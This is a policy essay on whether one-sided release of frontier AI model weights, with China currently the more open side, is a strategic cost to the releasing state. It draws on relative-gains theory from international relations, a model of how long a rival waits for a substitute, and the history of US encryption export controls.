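# The strategic costs of one-sided openness in frontier AI between rival states

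## Open weights, and which states release them

Openness in frontier AI is one-sided when developers in one state consistently publish clearly more of their most capable models than developers in a rival state do. Publishing a model mainly means publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone who has them run and change the model. Critics think the more open state hands a competitor useful technology and gets little back. Others think it comes out ahead because foreigners adopt its models and build on them. Much of this argument developed around American releases, but in late 2026 China is the more open side. American firms keep their strongest models closed, while the leading Chinese firms publish the weights of most of theirs.

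### What a download contains

A language model is a very large calculation. The computer converts text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights in a fixed order to predict the next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The weights are stored in files on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. The model is the largest open model in the world by parameter count, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily.

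An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Outsiders send questions through an app or an API (a channel by which one program makes requests of another), and the developer's computers send back answers.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and has the hardware can run the model privately. The developer does not see the questions, which matters to companies that may not send their records to someone else's server. Nor can the developer charge for each question or cut the user off. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to improve it at a particular job. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories this way, using domestic open models and its own production-line data.

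A developer who hosts a model can protect against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring and filtering the traffic on its servers. The filters don't apply to a downloaded copy, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often do this easily. One response is to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

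Model weights do not show how to repeat the training that produced them. For that, a rival laboratory would want the training data and code, and developers seldom publish both. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Careful writers therefore call such releases "open weights" and reserve "open source" for releases that meet a stricter standard, although Chinese officials and much of the press use the two terms interchangeably.

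Anyone who downloads the weights also needs the computing power to run them. At one byte each, 2.8 trillion weights fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, well over a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights (about 104 billion) for each fragment of text, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the hardware for running the most capable models at full capacity costs up to millions of dollars. People with less money can run smaller models, but the results are weaker. Mozilla measured the difference on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. The leading models scored in the fifties in October 2026. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and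 the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 below.

Nobody can recall open weights once they are released. The developer can delete its own download page, but other people's copies keep working, and Hedlin points out that this leaves no "kill switch". By contrast, the developer of a hosted model can patch it, withdraw it or refuse to serve customers in a particular country. Open weights become available to everyone at once, including rivals, and a government that regrets a release can only act on future ones.

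Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities. It does not require access to the weights, so closed models with paying customers are also exposed to it. American firms have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models.

### The ladder from closed to public

Openness comes in degrees. The table sets out the main rungs.

| Rung | What outsiders get | Example |
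|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Research models that a laboratory reserves for its own staff |
| Hosted access | Answers, through the developer's app or API | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Open weights | The weights, under a licence | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
| Full publication | Weights, training data and training code | Switzerland's national model |

The word "closed" usually covers the first two rungs. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open models, describes release as a gradient. Licences alone create many steps within the third rung. Alibaba limited some versions of its Qwen2.5 model to research in 2024, then published Qwen3 in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and resell the work and grants permission to use the patents involved. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) had a licence nearly as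 permissive, but products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to credit the model.

Some releases fall between the third and fourth rungs. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also released a technical report and key parts of its training software infrastructure, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The American chip maker NVIDIA goes further with its Nemotron models, supplying datasets and training recipes, as Briski (2026) describes in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. Counting published weights misses part of what a state's developers give away. A foreign laboratory may learn more about training from a small model released with its recipe than from a huge model released without one.

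A model can also become more open over time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 as a hosted service only and promised the weights by November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records both the promise and the prices. The weights were available by November 5. For those two weeks the model was, in practice, closed, and Moonshot was the only company selling access to it.

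### Who releases what in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest American models, sell access to them and keep the weights. On September 1, 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open, by Mozilla's tally. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke that pattern in October. Willison reports that it entered the index at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three American flagships at 53. This was the highest position relative to the frontier that any model with open weights (or, on that day, a promise of them) had reached. Such rankings tend to last only until the next release, and American laboratories have since released newer closed models. Over a longer period, open models have trailed the best closed ones by some months.

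The most capable open models are nearly all Chinese, and four families stand out: GLM from Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University; Kimi from Moonshot; DeepSeek from the Hangzhou firm of the same name, whose parent is a hedge fund; and Qwen from the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba. In September 2026 Hedlin listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as the leading examples. Since then Moonshot has added K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek has released a revised V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Z.ai chose the same licence for GLM-4.5 in 2025. Behind these four, more than a dozen other Chinese organisations, including Tencent and Baidu, publish strong models.

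American firms publish open models as well, but smaller ones. OpenAI released its gpt-oss family in August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). By December 2025, five Chinese laboratories had 22 releases ranked above the larger gpt-oss model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers. Meinhardt and colleagues, who made the count, warn that developers can game such leaderboards, but the gap was wide enough that the Chinese lead over gpt-oss is probably real.

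Among American companies, NVIDIA releases open weights most regularly. One of its current models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, has about 30 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and is available under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. In December 2026 NVIDIA announced a Nemotron 4 family, with the first model due in early 2027. Meta offers Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal device. These models are useful, and some are more fully documented than any from China, but none is the best model the United States can make, whereas the Chinese firms release the weights of their flagships.

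Countries other than China and the United States play a smaller part. In December 2025, the French company Mistral had the only open model from outside those two countries among the 25 best on Chatbot Arena.

### How China became the more open side

Until 2024 the leading family of open-weight models was Llama, released by the American company Meta. Many Chinese laboratories built their first language models on top of Llama. They were in a hurry because the United States had restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training such models in October 2022, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT the month after.

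DeepSeek shifted the balance in open-weight models on January 20, 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. R1 was good, cheap to run and free to download. Within days, its success led NVIDIA to lose more market value in one day than any company in American stock market history. R1's licence also dropped the limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use that DeepSeek had placed on V3, released only weeks earlier. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models based on Qwen and Meta's Llama and published those too, adding a Chinese model's abilities to an American company's open weights. Other Chinese firms came under pressure to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among the loudest defenders of closed models in China, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

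In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for American open models. In the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) describe this as a shift for the United States away from closed models, and note that China's own plan makes the same call in different terms. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models within weeks of the American plan, but more than a year later the strongest American models were all still closed.

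Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before, and The Wire China reported that within a day it had displaced Anthropic's best model at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. Webster, who read the whole speech, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided what to do when they conflict. Many listeners instead took the speech as a decision to back open weights whatever the risk, but openness was the first of four points, and the second demanded "security and controllability". The phrase about open source also predates the present models, since it goes back to a 2017 Chinese government plan. Webster's reading seems right, and it fits what the government did in the months before and after the speech.

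### Firms decide, states set the limits

In both China and the United States, companies decide whether to release their models' weights, and they have business reasons for their choices. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of Kimi K3's launch because it had run out of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that a firm in that position might give its weights away so that other companies can run the model on their own machines, which lets it reach many more users than Moonshot's hardware could serve. Alibaba rents out cloud computing and hopes that people who adopt Qwen will become customers. A celebrated release also helps a start-up attract investors and staff. American laboratories, with far more chips and a large income from hosted access, have less to gain from releasing weights.

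The Chinese state did not simply order the policy, either. Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek rose with little or no direct state support, and that the premier, Li Qiang, invited its founder to a government symposium only after V3 had made the company famous. The state has mostly helped by creating favourable conditions, for instance by investing in engineering education and computing infrastructure and suggesting that universities count open-source work when they evaluate researchers. Some local governments have also provided funding. The US Department of Energy runs the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models.

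Governments can also block open releases. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. American officials influence closed releases too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that July only after a government review, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. Beijing has at least as much power over its own firms. Webster argues that since the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, and allowed all three, its officials cannot have thought the risk unacceptable. The inference is fair, though it rests on the officials' silence. Their tolerance may have limits. The authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).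 In October, two ministries proposed that firms register before exporting certain AI technologies. Two firms have already done so, Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

Governments can block an open-weight release more easily than they can bring one about through permission or encouragement. The US or Chinese government could probably stop a release with a phone call or a regulation. Getting a private company to publish a flagship model it would rather sell is much harder, and neither government has yet tried to force one to do so.

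## What one-sided openness is, and when it counts as a strategic cost

Every frontier developer shares some things and withholds others, so calling one country more open than another requires a way to compare them. It helps to treat openness as a set of flows out of each country, in the form of weights, papers, data, skilled people or access to a market. For each flow, we can ask what developers release, how close it is to the best model anyone has, how long outsiders wait for it, and what terms come with it.

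In late 2026, whether the United States or China is more open depends on the kind of openness. Chinese firms are far ahead in releasing model weights, but American firms sell access to stronger models, and NVIDIA gives away more training data and recipes than the leading Chinese firms do.

Openness is one-sided only if the difference also lasts, so a two-week head start doesn't count. Nobody has a standard way to compare the value of a paper with that of a set of model weights, so any overall comparison of openness is a judgement. It is safer to specify which kind of release is one-sided. Between China and the United States, it is the release of flagship models' weights.

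### Older models, papers without weights, and distillation

A rival may reliably publish weights, but only those of models it replaced a year ago. A company that wants a cheap private model to sort invoices may be happy with one of these, but a frontier laboratory gains almost nothing because it already has something better. The exchange is one-sided when one country's delay is longer than the other's. Two countries that both publish a year late are equally open. If one publishes at once and the other a year late, the slower publisher can study its rival's newest work while keeping its own hidden, for as long as the policies last. This is one-sided openness with partial reciprocity.

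A rival that publishes papers but no weights shares know-how while withholding the model itself. Anyone with the weights can use the model immediately but learns little about how to make one. Papers explain much more about that, though acting on them takes chips, data and staff. A country with strong laboratories might well prefer its rival's papers to its rival's weights. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate forms with different effects, which seems the right approach here too. A rival that publishes only papers is clearly less open about weights than a state that releases them, but whether it is less open overall depends on what the papers contain.

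Distillation is the most awkward case. If the American accusations against Chinese firms are right, American ability has been reaching China without any American decision to release it. This strengthens China much as a gift would, though only some of a model's abilities carry across. It isn't openness, and the United States could hardly present it as its half of a bargain, since American firms want it to stop. China is the more open side in policy, but the difference in what each side ends up with would be smaller, and some of the ability in the models Chinese firms publish may have come from American models.

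### Like for like, or a rough balance over time

People who complain that a rival gives nothing back may have either of two standards in mind, which Keohane distinguished in "Reciprocity in International Relations" (*International Organization*, 1986). Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equal value between specified partners, as in a well-defined agreement between two governments. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, the partners may be a whole group, and norms of obligation matter. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted economic exchange, in which the parties specify the benefits exactly and need no trust, with social exchange, which is vaguer and continues over time.

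In AI, specific reciprocity would mean that each country publishes a flagship model in the same quarter. Diffuse reciprocity would look more like what happened with Llama. Chinese laboratories built on it, and DeepSeek later used R1 to improve it and published the result. Nobody arranged that return, and nobody could have predicted its timing or value.

Published weights suit diffuse reciprocity, because a public download has no specified partner and the publisher cannot withhold it from one country alone. Specific reciprocity would need a form of release that a developer can make conditional.

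Keohane thought neither kind of reciprocity was a perfect formula for cooperation. Under specific reciprocity, the two sides have to agree on what equals what, such as how many papers match one flagship model, and either can use a disagreement as a reason to stop. Under diffuse reciprocity, a rival can take for years while promising a return that never comes. Anyone who defends one-sided release on diffuse grounds ought to name a date by which the return should have appeared, since otherwise no evidence could count against their claim.

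The return may also take a form that is hard to see. Keohane discusses relations between patrons and clients, in which goods sometimes flow mostly to the client. Theorists of social exchange argue that the client gives deference in return, which the patron can later turn into material advantage. A state whose models the rest of the world depends on might gain similar deference, which download counts would not measure.

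### Two baselines

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether their developers release the weights of their flagship models. The invented numbers in this table show each state's own gain compared with both staying closed, with A's gain first.

| | B releases | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases** | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **A stays closed** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |

If only A releases its model, A gains 3 overall. It gains 4 from foreign users, recruits and outside improvements, but its firms lose 1 in sales to people who run free copies instead. B gains 5 because it gets a working model for free.

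Defenders of one-sided release compare the payoffs in the right-hand column, where A gets 3 by staying open and 0 by closing. A needs this comparison to decide whether to close, because it chooses only its row and B chooses the column. Critics are also correct that A gets 3 when it could have had 6 in the top row, but A can get 6 only if B opens too. Showing that the exchange is unfair therefore doesn't show that A would do better by ending it.

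If foreign companies run the free copies so cheaply that A's firms lose 5 in sales rather than 1, A's gain from releasing alone falls from 3 to −1, and A does better by closing. B's behaviour and gain don't change. The critic is now right about policy because of A's larger losses in its own market.

People confuse these baselines in other fields. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024) describes the 1993 border agreement between China and India as a relative loss for India, because it confirmed the existing line and India wanted more. But India lost nothing compared with its position before the agreement.

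Closing can still make sense as a bargaining move. Keohane quotes a 1984 lecture by Arthur Dunkel, the director-general of the GATT, the agreement that then governed world trade. Dunkel saw no economic sense in a country answering foreign barriers by making its own economy less efficient, but he added that it may be worth postponing one's own liberalisation if other countries then bring theirs forward. In the table, A would be giving up 3 now in the hope of 6 later. That may be a good bet, but it depends on how B responds, so it needs evidence about B.

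### Relative gains

So far A has looked only at its own payoff and has not counted B's gain of 5 as a loss. Political scientists call this a concern for absolute gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that states also care about relative gains, meaning how their gain compares with the other side's. He was defending realism, which explains international politics by the insecurity of states with no government above them. He quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who held that an insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?" because a state that gains twice as much as another may use its surplus to damage or destroy it.

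Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

The value of a deal to a state is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. If A releases alone, V is 3 and W is 5, so U = 3 − 2k. The release is worth 3 to A if k is 0, meaning A cares only about its own gain, and 1 if k is 1. At k = 1.5 it is worth nothing, and above that A does better to stay closed. More generally, when the rival gains more, release stops benefiting the state once k reaches V/(W − V).

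A one-sided release therefore counts as a strategic cost when U falls below what the state would have had by staying closed. It isn't enough for the rival to gain more. At k = 1, A loses 2 relative to B but is still right to release.

When the rival gains *less* than the releaser, the gap changes sign, and a state that worries about its rival has more reason to release. Including the damage from B's new strength in V and also setting a high k counts the same harm twice.

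Lieshout's *Neo-institutional Realism* (1992) applies Grieco's formula to a case in which one state gains 25 and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. But Grieco also wrote that a state will decline a deal if its partner gains more, and by that rule it should refuse. Lieshout treats this conflict as a flaw in the formula, but the rule seems more at fault, since states do sometimes accept the smaller share of a good deal. With k at 0.72, the state in his example would refuse, so the decision can depend on a small difference in k, which nobody can measure precisely.

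His other, more serious objection is that Grieco compares the two gains with each other and leaves out the status quo. Lieshout points out that a state may hate that an ally will gain more from an alliance and still join because the alternative is destruction. It may also refuse a deal in which it gains more than its partner, because it prefers the status quo. Likewise, W should measure only what the release adds to what the rival would have had anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts independent development, theft, distillation, purchases through intermediaries and foreign releases among the routes to a substitute. If B would have got 4 of its gain of 5 by such routes, W is 1, and the release is worth 3 + 2k to A, which is positive however much A fears B.

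A rival can also close the gap by giving something back. Suppose B, having gained 5, gives A something worth 1, perhaps access to its market. Both then gain 4, so the release benefits A at any k. Governments have made such transfers. Grieco cites research which found that Europe's attempt at monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining disproportionately. When its successor, the European Monetary System, began, special subsidies helped bring in Italy and Ireland. None of those countries was West Germany's enemy, so states can care strongly about relative gains even when they aren't enemies.

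### How the weight changes the game

The formula gives the value to A of each of the four outcomes in the table at different weights. B's position mirrors A's if B weighs the gap in the same way.

| k | Both release | Only B releases | Only A releases | Neither releases | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Release, whatever B does |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | The opposite of what B does |
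| 2 | 6 | 9 | −1 | 0 | Stay closed, whatever B does |

At k = 2 the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by closing, whatever the other does, so both close and get 0, though both would prefer the 6 from releasing together.

In the row for k = 1, one-sided openness is stable. If B is closed, A would rather release and get 1 than close and get 0. If A releases, B would rather stay closed and get 7. A would prefer B's position but has no reason to close. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, and it holds for any k between 0.5 and 1.5. In that range, evidence that the closed side is doing better would not be evidence that the open side had made a mistake.

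### Replies to the relative-gains argument

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states. He found that this concern matters much less when there are more than two states, or when the states' absolute gains don't already form a prisoner's dilemma. The invented table fits the second finding, since its absolute gains don't form a dilemma and one appears only when k is above 1.5.

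Falling behind one rival matters less when a state competes with many. Suppose A's release is worth 3 to A, 5 to B and 1 to each of four other states. A falls behind B by 2, but the five other states gain only 1.8 on average, so A pulls ahead of that average by 1.2. If A is competing with all five, the release looks good.

How far this helps depends on who A's competitors are. Snidal accepted that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate, and frontier AI seems to fit that description, since nearly all the strongest models come from two countries. His reply is stronger for the contest over foreign users, in which many countries' firms take part, than for the military balance between Washington and Beijing. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the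 realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal answered with a further proof that the dilution does not depend on those assumptions.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains where k comes from. It uses a simple game in which states' concern for relative gains changes with the constraints they face, without assuming that concern from the start. Many of the differences between realists and their opponents then become special cases of one model. By Miller's account, Powell went further in 1994, arguing that scholars had been treating concern for relative gains as a cause when it is an effect of the security environment.

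Powell's reply is the most useful one for AI because it lets people argue about k with evidence instead of treating it as a matter of temperament. The weight should be higher the more easily a rival could turn its gain into a weapon, so it should differ from one release to another, even between the same two countries. It should be higher for a model that finds security holes in other people's software than for one that drafts product descriptions. If Moonshot did remove hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, as the company says, the American and Chinese governments should both give a little less weight to any gap that opens from copying such releases. Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive but said that it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

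The leader in a technology probably has more to lose from openness than the follower. Tucker's *Partners and Rivals* (1991) models collaboration in advanced technology between potential competitors, in which the stronger partner weighs its own benefit against the ground it would lose to the weaker one. A release by the country with the best model can help its rival advance, while a release by the country in second place helps the leader's best laboratory much less, although it may help the leader's smaller firms a good deal. So American and Chinese openness need not have the same strategic cost, even if the files are the same size and the licences identical.

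Miller, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, finds the whole debate misconceived. When states bargain over something worth fighting for, such as territory, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, so all gains are relative. Weights are different from territory because A keeps its copy after B downloads one. But some uses of weights are competitive, since two firms can't both win the same customer and two armies can't both have the upper hand. Whether a release shares a benefit or gives up an advantage therefore depends on which uses one considers.

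Bostrom asked a different question, whether openness is good for the world. He thought most short-term effects of more openness in AI were beneficial and the longer-term effects were complex. Openness about safety measures and a developer's goals seemed good to him, whether one cares only about people now alive or about future generations too. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities might make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. Developers in a close race would be more likely to skip any safety method that causes delay or limits performance, because using it might make them lose.

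Grieco's formula is a reasonable guide to rivalry, but it handles shared danger poorly, so it fits neither worry about safety well. If A publishes a method that makes B's models safer, B gains and W goes up, so the formula shows a loss for a state that fears B. Yet A is better off if its rival's systems don't fail. If a release tightens the race so that both sides cut corners on safety, both lose, and the gap between them may not change.

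### The argument in four premises

The case that one-sided release is a strategic cost now comes down to four claims:

1. The release gives the rival something it would not soon have had.
2. The rival can turn it into strength.
3. What comes back is worth less than what went out.
4. The releaser's other gains do not make up the difference.

If all four hold, the releasing state would have done better to stay closed.

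In the formula, W is large only if the rival lacked the technology and can use it. V is small only if little comes back from the rival or from anywhere else. The weight k sets how large V must be to "make up the difference", so two people who agree on every fact about a release may still disagree about the last claim because one thinks war is much more likely.

The argument fails if any one of its claims is false. If the rival would have had an equivalent within weeks, the release gives it little, however good its engineers are. If it has the files but lacks the chips or people to exploit them, it gains little practical benefit. If it gives back as much as it took, in papers, recruits or market access, the exchange was not one-sided, even though the two states gave different things. A state can also lose ground to its rival through a release and still gain overall because the rest of the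 world adopted its models.

The two claims may be true of one release and false of the next, and each needs separate evidence for Chinese and American releases. With a Chinese flagship model, the first claim is hard to establish for the best American laboratories, because they have stronger models of their own. It is easier to establish for an American manufacturer that wants a strong model on its own servers, but the second claim still requires evidence that the manufacturer's gain adds to American strength against China. With an American flagship, the first claim is easier to establish, and the second depends on how much Chinese firms can do with limited computing power.

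Calling openness a strategic cost tacitly assumes that staying closed was possible. A government may be able to stop its own firms from publishing their models, but the capabilities of closed models still leak through distillation, and developers in other countries may publish similar models. The cost of openness should therefore be measured against what rivals would have had if the state had tried to stay closed.

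Each alleged cost should also be checked for whether it would disappear if the rival reciprocated. If one country's laboratories learn from the other's weights but publish none of their own, reciprocity would fix the imbalance, so it is a cost of one-sidedness. Criminals who download a model and use it for fraud could do so just as easily if the rival published its models too, and they would have more to choose from. Fraud is therefore a cost of open weights. Lost sales are mostly a cost of open weights as well, since a rival's free models would hardly bring back customers who left for free copies. Bostrom feared that openness would tighten the race, and reciprocity would tighten it further.

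Military use is harder to classify. If B's armed forces adopt A's published model, B could restore the balance by publishing its own only if A's forces had a use for it. If A's forces already have something better, they gain nothing and the harm to A remains. A government that restricts a model because it fears a hostile army should therefore be wary of lifting the restriction in exchange for the rival's weights.

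## Would the rival have got the technology anyway? Cryptography export controls and AI today

The first premise is that a release gives the rival something it would not soon have had. Testing this requires finding out how long the rival would otherwise have taken to get it.

### Putting a number on the wait

Commey treats the wait as random. Suppose substitutes turn up at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that the rival has one by time t is then

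1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Publishing the weights raises that chance to 1 on the first day, so release adds only the remaining share, e^(−λt), of what the capability is worth to the rival. With an average wait of six months, λ is 2, and at a one-year horizon release adds e^(−2), or about 14 percent of the full uplift. With an average wait of three years, λ is one third and the share is about 72 percent.

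The horizon matters as much as the rate:

| Average wait for a substitute | Share added at 3 months | At 1 year | At 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 14% | under 1% |
| 1 year | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 3 years | 92% | 72% | 37% |

The left-hand figures matter to a company bidding for a contract this quarter, and the right-hand ones to a defence ministry planning for the next decade. Adding up the share over all future time gives 1/λ, so on average, release gives the rival extra use of the capability for as long as it would otherwise have waited.

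Rivals usually have several routes to a substitute, and in the model their rates add up. Three independent routes, each with an average wait of two years, have a combined rate of 1.5 a year and an average wait of eight months. Blocking one route lengthens the wait only to a year.

Some of the model's assumptions are crude. It assumes a constant rate of success, so a laboratory two years into its own project is no closer to succeeding than when it began. It treats each actor's wait for a substitute as independent, which leaves out foreign releases that give everyone a substitute at once, the way many people now get one. It also assumes that an actor has either an adequate substitute or none, which leaves out partial substitutes.

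Commey's model ranks release policies for a social planner, who adds up benefits and harms across society regardless of which state comes out ahead. Its rates are illustrative. The baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years, but nobody has measured either figure. The rankings depend heavily on such inputs. Across 2,048 combinations, keeping an AI model on the developer's servers permanently came out best in 18 percent of cases, but that share ranged from 8 to 32 percent as Commey narrowed or widened the limits on the inputs. For a rivalry between states, the useful part is the term e^(−λt), a discount factor to apply to W, the rival's gain in Grieco's formula.

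A state agency can steal weights or distil a hosted model through intermediaries, but a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. If the agency finds substitutes faster, withholding a model also keeps it from the volunteer for longer. Release may still be the wrong choice. In one of Commey's examples, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to it, so release adds slightly more to the adversary than to the defenders (0.68 against 0.61).

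### When encryption was a munition

The argument that a rival would have got the technology anyway can be partly tested against history, because the United States spent decades trying to keep encryption from foreigners even though it could be freely copied. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 US law classed strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and wanted them to stay readable.

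Export controls on encryption troubled few people while it was a specialist's tool. Then software companies began building it into products for everybody, and in 1992 their trade association made a deal with the government. Companies could export mass-market programs after a quick review if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, shipped a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers to find the key to a test message from the 40-bit version in eight days. By January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, needed only three and a half hours to break a 40-bit cipher.

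Foreigners could already get stronger encryption. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had published a free encryption program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in June 1991, and copies spread abroad over the internet almost at once. Volunteers outside the United States released version 2 in 1992, with a cipher designed in Switzerland. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because books did not need an export licence.

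Daniel Bernstein challenged the same oddity in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley he wanted to publish an encryption method he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held the next year that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, ruling two to one that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained that speech. The court then decided to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before any final ruling.

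Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the whole policy. The council's committee included former senior officials, and most of its members received security clearances to see the secret evidence. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The committee recommended relaxing the export controls step by step, starting with 56-bit keys, while keeping some controls in place.

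The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list late that year, but it let firms export 56-bit products easily only if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. Few foreign customers wanted such products. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

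In June 1999 Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and four colleagues published a survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. They counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers, and the team judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average. One of the five worked for Network Associates, which then owned PGP and wanted to sell it abroad, but anyone could check the list product by product. In January 2000 the U.S. government let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to almost every country after a single review.

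### Whom the controls delayed

Hoffman's survey is good evidence that foreigners could buy strong encryption, but poor evidence that they used it. Defenders of the controls could accept every item on its list, because they never expected to stop a hostile government or a determined enthusiast. The Soviet Union had adopted a cipher with 256-bit keys in 1989, so the most serious rival had a substitute before the argument about web browsers began. But the controls could keep strong encryption out of the ordinary products that most people use without changing a setting, and American companies made most of those products.

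On that measure the controls worked for a while. Netscape had a 128-bit browser in 1995, but foreigners could not freely download a browser that strong until 2000. An Australian program called Fortify could upgrade the weak version, but most people don't patch their browsers. The National Research Council's committee, which wanted looser rules, accepted that controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. Five more years of weak defaults are very useful to an agency that intercepts foreign communications.

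The controls' share of the blame for the wider delay is less clear. Google did not encrypt Gmail by default until 2010, a decade after liberalisation, and encrypted pages did not make up half of those loaded in Firefox until around 2017. Cost, slow computers and indifference must explain much of that. Perhaps the web's designers would have built encryption in from the start if the law had let them ship it everywhere, but there is no way to test this.

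The controls also hurt American companies and users. The National Research Council's committee thought a plausible minimum for lost sales was a few hundred million dollars a year, far below the industry's forecasts. Some companies sold one weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two, so their American customers also got weaker protection. In 1996 Lotus adopted a compromise for Notes, its office email program, that reflected badly on American software. Foreign customers got 64-bit keys, but the program encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could decrypt them, which left the agency with 40 to guess.

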